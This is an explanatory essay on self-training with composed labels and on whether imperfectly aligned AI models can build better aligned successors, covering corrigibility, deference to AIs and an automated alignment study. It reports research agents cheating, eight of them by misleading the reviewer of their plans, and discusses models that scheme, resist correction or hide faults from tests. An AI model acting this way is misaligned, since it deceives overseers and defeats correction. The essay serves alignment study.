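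In the first task, a small model had to find a route through a grid of walls, starting with single rooms. In each of 12 rounds, the researchers connected more rooms with corridors, and the rule made labels by joining the model's routes through the rooms with the moves through the corridors. The rule is always valid, so a label can be wrong only if a route through some room is wrong.

The model's accuracy at the start made an enormous difference. A model that solved 99.4% of single rooms went on to solve 80.9% of grids with 2 to 13 rooms, while one that solved 79.9% of single rooms reached only 19.4%. The accuracy of the labels helps to explain this:

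| Accuracy on one room at the start | Wrong labels, 2 rooms | Wrong labels, 13 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 79.9% | 38.1% | 77.1% |
| 90.4% | 17.5% | 48.5% |
| 95.0% | 10.3% | 32.2% |
| 99.4% | 1.2% | 4.7% |

After the last round of training on the model's direct answers to the larger grids, the resulting model solved no grid with more than one room.

Wrong labels were not the only source of error. With the best starting model, about 95% of the 13-room labels were right, but the trained model solved only 47% of new 13-room grids. The starting model solved 76.5% when the researchers split the test grids into rooms and joined its routes. Training let the model solve grids without this decomposition, but much less accurately.

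Shin and colleagues prove a simple bound on the labels:

share of wrong labels ≤ share with a wrong part + share the rule gets wrong even when every part is right

Composed labels are therefore more accurate than the model's direct answers whenever the right-hand side of the bound is below the model's direct error. The bound doesn't require independent errors, and their example shows how much the pattern of errors can matter. With ten parts that are each right 90% of the time, 90% of the composed labels are right if all ten parts fail on the same problems, 35% are right if the errors are independent, and none are right if each part fails on a different tenth of the problems. So composed labels are more accurate when errors in different parts fall on the same problems, whereas voting suffers when different copies make the same error on one part.

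### A faulty rule and missing examples

Wrong parts were one of three ways the scheme failed. Another was that the rule itself was sometimes wrong, as in an addition task. The rule split long numbers into blocks, had the model add each pair of blocks, and wrote the sums side by side. This works for 1133 + 2244, because 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77 give 3377. It fails for 1160 + 2245, where 60 + 45 = 105 carries a digit into the next block, so the rule gives 33105 instead of 3405.

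Better answers to the parts can't correct this. Longer numbers have more places where a carry can cross between blocks, and in the last round only 3% of the labels for the longest sums were right. A program can detect these carries from the block sums alone, and filtering out the sums that contain them raised accuracy on sums of 8 to 23 digits from 33.5% to 93.7%.

The filtered model could also add numbers with carries between blocks, although the filter had removed all such examples from the composed labels. Its training data still included carries inside blocks, and it may have learned to apply them at any position. The learner clearly surpassed its helper here, since the original model combined with the same rule got only 23.2% of the test sums right.

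A filter could not repair the third failure. The task was to find the longest run of a repeated digit in a string. The rule split the string in two and took the longer of the two runs that the model found, which gives the wrong answer when the longest run crosses the join. Discarding those strings leaves only correct labels, but none of the remaining strings contains a run longer than those in the original training examples. The trained model scored 97.6% overall on strings of 11 to 83 digits, but its accuracy fell almost to zero on the rare strings where a run across the join was three digits longer than any run on either side.

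The addition model generalised to cases missing from its labels, but the run-length model did not. Shin and colleagues point out that the missing sums required a familiar operation in a new position, while the missing strings required answers that appeared in none of the labels.

### Programs and multi-step questions

The same patterns appeared with language models on more realistic tasks. In one task, Qwen3.5-2B first learned 119 text-processing commands individually, then trained to write chains of them from a description of each step. The rule joined the model's own commands into the chains it trained on, which grew from two commands to three, then four. In the first round, 91% of the composed labels were right, compared with 8% of the model's direct attempts.

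After three rounds, the model got 83% to 94% of chains right, depending on their length. These included chains of five and six commands, which were longer than any in training. A model trained on its own direct attempts never exceeded 11%. But label accuracy fell to 81% by the third round, because longer chains have more places where errors can occur.

Here too, accuracy depended on which commands the training chains covered. Shin and colleagues left 30 of the commands out of the chains, although they still trained the model on each one individually. Average accuracy was 88% on chains with none of these 30 commands, 73% on chains with one and 46% on chains made up entirely of them.

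In the other task, models answered questions that require several facts, such as when the person who issued a certain proclamation died. The model answered a series of sub-questions, each of which included the answer to the previous one. In the first round, only 45% of the smallest model's labels and 65% of the largest model's were right, because the models often made mistakes at the final step. These labels were still better than direct answers. After three rounds, models trained on them scored 11 to 17 points higher than models trained on their own direct answers.

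Some labels were right even though the answer to one of the steps didn't match the reference answer. For four-step questions, these made up 31% to 37% of all composed labels. Some of the mismatches are probably only differences in wording, since the step comparison didn't accept alternative names. But a final step that is also given the original question and the source passages can sometimes reach the right answer despite an earlier mistake, which the ten-part calculation doesn't account for.

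### Wrong labels as a warm start

Composed labels can be useful even when too many are wrong for the scheme to continue on its own. In a further experiment, a small model trained on chains of one or two operations had to apply five operations to a string of letters. Reinforcement learning alone did not improve the model, because it never produced a right answer and so never received a reward.

Shin and colleagues then trained the model briefly on 512 composed labels, of which 77% were right. This raised its accuracy from 0% to 11.5%. If each attempt at every problem had an 11.5% chance of success, a group of 16 attempts would contain at least one right answer 86% of the time, so reinforcement learning would usually have a right answer to reward. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to 19.2% with half the computing budget of the run that had failed.

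The wrong labels did little lasting harm because training switched to an exact checker once right answers were common enough to find. On Python programs that combined three functions, the model already produced some right answers without the warm start, and the warm start mainly made learning faster. With it, the model reached 55.6% using half the budget, while reinforcement learning alone reached 54.3% using all of it.

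The string model still had much room to improve. Before any of this training, it could already solve 77.3% of the same problems when given the operations one at a time.

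## Whether an imperfectly aligned model can build a better aligned successor

The helpers discussed so far make mistakes in their answers. A helper can also have slightly wrong aims, such as working more to please its overseers than to inform them. A model's aims here are whatever its behaviour consistently works toward, whether or not it has human-like motives. If such a model does the research behind its successor's training, the successor may have the same fault or a worse one. The fault need not be visible in the training data, because subliminal learning can pass a trait from one model to another through unrelated text.

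A model whose aims are nearly right might instead help people find its flaws and fix them in the next version. This self-correction is an important reason Christiano is more optimistic than Yudkowsky about imperfect copies.

### Why a near miss might correct itself

A model is corrigible if it accepts its overseers' corrections and helps carry them out. People often use the word for narrow behaviours, such as letting someone switch the model off. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano uses it more broadly, for a model that also keeps its overseers informed, helps them work out whether they built the right system, and leaves them in control.

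In this argument, a model normally prefers a successor that shares its own goals, so if those goals are a distorted version of its overseers', the distortion persists. A corrigible model instead prefers a successor that shares its overseers' preferences. It may be wrong about some of those preferences, but it needs to know very little to realise that its overseers would want the mistakes fixed. Each successor should therefore be closer to what the overseers want than the model that built it.

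Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction, a range of starting points that all lead to the same place. The majority-vote formula for self-training has such a basin, because any starting error rate below ½ shrinks to zero. He pictures successive AI systems walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of balancing on a beam.

He also expects the basin to be fairly easy to reach. Predicting that people want the off switch to work, or don't want a model to mislead them, takes much less knowledge than predicting everything they value. More capable models should be better at predicting such preferences.

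The reason a model accepts correction matters, though. A model whose long-term goals nearly match its overseers' might cooperate because that seems the best way to achieve its own goals. It may behave just like a corrigible model at first, but once it notices a difference between its goals and theirs, it has a reason to resist correction. Christiano thinks even a slight difference could make the two sides adversaries.

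Christiano relies on corrigibility in iterated amplification too. The aims of many copies working together may drift, but as long as the group stays corrigible, it will keep trying to correct the drift. This lets him treat failures as separate events, as in reliability amplification, where each copy is classed as good or bad.

He admits that the argument is informal and simplified. Some small changes to a model would destroy its corrigibility, so developers would have to make such changes unlikely. Corrigibility also does not protect a model that has learned it from failing on unfamiliar inputs. We can calculate the edge of the basin exactly for voting, but nobody has a comparable formula for aims.

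### Trusting models with safety research

Greenblatt and Stastny, in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), consider a developer who hands models nearly all the work of aligning their successors, managing outside dangers and making strategic decisions. They hope the first of these models will be in a "Basin of Good Deference", meaning it is aligned, wise and competent enough to make its successors more so without causing a catastrophe along the way.

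Corrigibility alone wouldn't be enough for this, because a model could sincerely want correction and still build a much more capable successor too soon. Greenblatt and Stastny don't know exactly what would be enough, but as a reasonable target the first models should:

- not be scheming, which means secretly working against their developers while appearing cooperative;
- accept changes and shutdown through an official channel;
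- make a real effort on work that nobody can check;
- have judgment comparable to that of the best human safety researchers;
- stay aligned while doing work that would take people years or decades.

The models would then improve their successors' alignment and judgment, develop better tests, and try to gain more time for safety work. At first, people could make up for some of the models' weaknesses, for example by making the strategic decisions themselves.

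Greenblatt and Stastny assume that developers deal separately with scheming and anything else that could make behavioural tests misleading, such as poisoned training data or a model that acts differently when it recognises a test. They would also hand over to models only slightly above the minimum capability needed, because weaker models are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme. Such models might already work more than 30 times as fast as people, so developers would have little reason to wait for smarter ones.

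The models also need enough time. Greenblatt and Stastny compare the research effort needed to stay in the basin with the effort needed to increase capability, and call the ratio a tax. If the tax is 100%, increasing capability while staying in the basin takes twice the effort of increasing capability alone. They think the tax could be close to zero or as high as 1,000%.

They tentatively put the chance of success above 90%, given a good start and a small lead, perhaps a month, over outside dangers. They are fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but worry that it may be very hard to reach, and they describe a rushed handover as hugely risky.

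It would also be hard to tell whether a model had reached the basin. One proposed test has the model do research in a field where people know the answers but the model doesn't. Another trains models with deliberately weakened oversight, then uses better oversight to see how much worse they behave. If slightly weaker oversight makes them behave much worse, developers should expect trouble on work that nobody can check. People might need years to review a trial project that the models could complete in weeks.

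A more modest argument for handing the work to models compares them with the people they would replace. Human researchers make mistakes, leak secrets and seek approval, so a model doesn't have to be perfect to be the safer choice. If the first models protect their successors' alignment as well as people would, and each generation preserves that ability, replacing people adds no risk. But the argument requires models that fail in different ways. If they are all copies of one model, a single persuasive bad idea could change every copy, with no human overseer left to notice. Even if the argument holds, it shows only that models would do no worse than people, who might also fail.

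### Faults that tests do not reveal

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) compares the plan to building a ship that the builders can test only on a lake. They can find and fix leaks there, but they can't test whether the ship would survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. To predict that, they need to understand what waves, salt and age do to each part. An AI system faces the equivalent of the storm after it has helped with ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself, and thought hard about why it does what it does.

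The essay accepts that testing and repair would quickly remove the visible faults, but argues that developers would then have nothing left to learn from, while faults that appear only under new conditions would remain. It gives examples from human psychology. Someone may have a desire they have never considered because it was out of reach. A habit may keep a person's behaviour acceptable until they examine it and drop it. Someone who tries to satisfy an imagined mentor may eventually learn enough to win every argument with them. Each of these could go unnoticed for years and then change what the person does, so a fault with little effect today may have a larger one as a model becomes more capable.

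Repairs can also hide faults. Suppose a model has 20 faults and tests reveal 15 of them. Retraining fixes 12, but for the other three the model only learns to behave well in situations that resemble the tests. The next round of tests finds nothing, although eight faults remain. Training a model to stop writing worrying thoughts in its reasoning can also hide a fault without removing it. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weak evidence about a model's motives once developers have used those tests to decide what to fix.

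One commenter asked whether the essay assumes that the model has no underlying corrigible motive. The author replied that this was closer to a conclusion, because many different motives fit the same training results, and training does little to select among those that would lead to different behavior later.

### Whether a model can report its own faults

A corrigible model could supply some of the missing information by telling its developers about its faults. According to the essay, this would probably be of limited help. Before conditions change, the model is mostly guessing about its future behaviour, just as the researchers are, and after conditions change, it may no longer cooperate.

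Another reply suggested a middle ground, in which the model notices a problem as it begins and reports it. The essay's author agreed that this could work for gradual changes, but expected many to happen too quickly, because a model may drop a habit as soon as it sees that the habit works against its goals. The commenter pointed out that people often take years to change habits they no longer endorse, and that religious people often lose their faith in stages. The author partly agreed, but said that a model doing AI research would have many more ways to change itself than a person does.

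A different commenter argued that a model that reasons well about evidence will remain correctable. Suppose a model is 99.9% sure it knows what its overseers want, and they are 100 times as likely to object if the model is wrong as if it is right. One objection lowers its confidence to 91%, and a second, independent one lowers it to 9%.

Overseers' objections can correct the model only if it treats them as evidence that it is wrong. If it expects overseers to object just as often when it is right as when it is wrong, no number of objections will change its conclusions. A fault in how the model weighs evidence can therefore prevent its own correction, unlike a mistaken belief about one preference.

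The essay's author also objected that such a model would stop deferring once it thought it had learned enough. The commenter accepted this, because by then the model should understand human values at least as well as people do. But a model with faulty standards could become just as confident without that understanding.

The essay calls this path "near guaranteed to fail". This conflicts less than it appears to with Greenblatt and Stastny's 90% estimate, which assumes a good start, with scheming and misleading tests already dealt with. The essay doubts that developers can get that far. Neither estimate comes from an experiment. The essay's comes from imagining flaws that could survive every test, and it acknowledges that this exercise may overestimate the danger by encouraging far-fetched examples. I don't think the argument supports near certainty, but it gives a good reason not to count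 a run of clean tests as evidence of a basin.

### When the overseers are wrong too

Overseers' corrections help only if they move the model in the right direction. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) points out that people may be wrong about their own values. They may reward moral certainty, for example, or prefer advisers who confirm what they already believe. A model that faithfully serves such people could help them make these faults permanent.

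The result is good only if the people and the model together also move toward better values, which requires a second basin of attraction. If that basin exists, corrigibility loses some of its advantage, because a model that tried to learn human values directly wouldn't need to get them exactly right either.

One reply suggested that the basin may be wide in some directions and narrow in others. People who reason carefully might remove mistakes faster than they add them, even if many of their specific moral views are wrong. Another reply argued that corrigibility at least makes today's mistakes less likely to become permanent. The essay's author doubted this, because overseers who don't want criticism could still lock in their views.

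There may also be several stable end points, because the model shapes the society that people grow up in, and those people then correct the model. They could approve of each step and still end up somewhere that people today would reject, such as a world where everyone is addicted to direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres.

### Claude agents and ten alignment failures

The nearest experimental evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 Anthropic study. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU and could not use benchmark data or imitation of a stronger model.

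A separate program scored each trained model on three to five benchmarks for the failure. For each benchmark, it measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these results. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 5% would score 32%, compared with an ordinary average of 55%, so agents had to improve on every benchmark. The program rejected methods that clearly reduced performance in maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

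| Failure | What the model does wrong | Distance closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's real goal | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows is false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect its output | 60% |
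| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information wrongly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark hidden from the agents. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further testing kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also did better on almost every failure in Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in adversarial conversations of one, three or five turns. The audits are a more independent test than the hidden benchmark, which the researchers had used to choose these methods. Agents that optimised only one benchmark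 did not find a method that generalised.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each agent score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

In an experiment closer to the question of successors, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the distance to a perfect score on an audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet had optimised its data against this kind of audit, so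 the score may overstate how well the improvement would generalise. The early version had also already been trained on some alignment-related data.

### How close this comes to the disputed case

These results show that a model can do useful alignment research for a more capable one when something outside the model measures success. They provide much less evidence about the basin, because the agents' own aims hardly affected which methods scored highest. An agent that cared only about its score could have submitted the same training methods and received the same marks. The correction came from the benchmarks, as it came from the interpreter and game engine in self-training.

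Without such a score, a research agent's faults would matter much more. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis and colleagues, warns that optimisation would concentrate an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The agents might also make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes or use arguments that people can't evaluate. Several agents might reach the same wrong conclusion, as voting copies of one model can, and developers could then become too confident that a system is safe.

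Monitors in the August study confirmed cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but eight tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans. None of the winning methods involved cheating. Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the count is weak evidence about agents that are.

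A model's attempt to repair itself can also make a fault worse. Chen and colleagues cite work by Africa and Mani in which training a model to be more consistent reinforced its existing misaligned tendencies. For this reason, the experiment with Sonnet and Opus tracked all ten failures together and rejected any solution that made one of them significantly worse. This safeguard works only for failures that someone has thought to measure. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a successor would probably go through.

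Research with measurable results could still help with the harder problem. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* proposes using agents to improve the tests themselves, including methods for detecting scheming. After its April 2026 weak-to-strong study, Anthropic likewise concluded that the main bottleneck was moving to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting.

A more direct test of the basin would start with models that have small faults deliberately planted in their goals. Each model would help train the next without access to an outside score, and the researchers would keep their own measure of the faults hidden from the models. If the basin exists, the faults should shrink over several generations, and repeating the test with larger starting faults should show where the basin ends.
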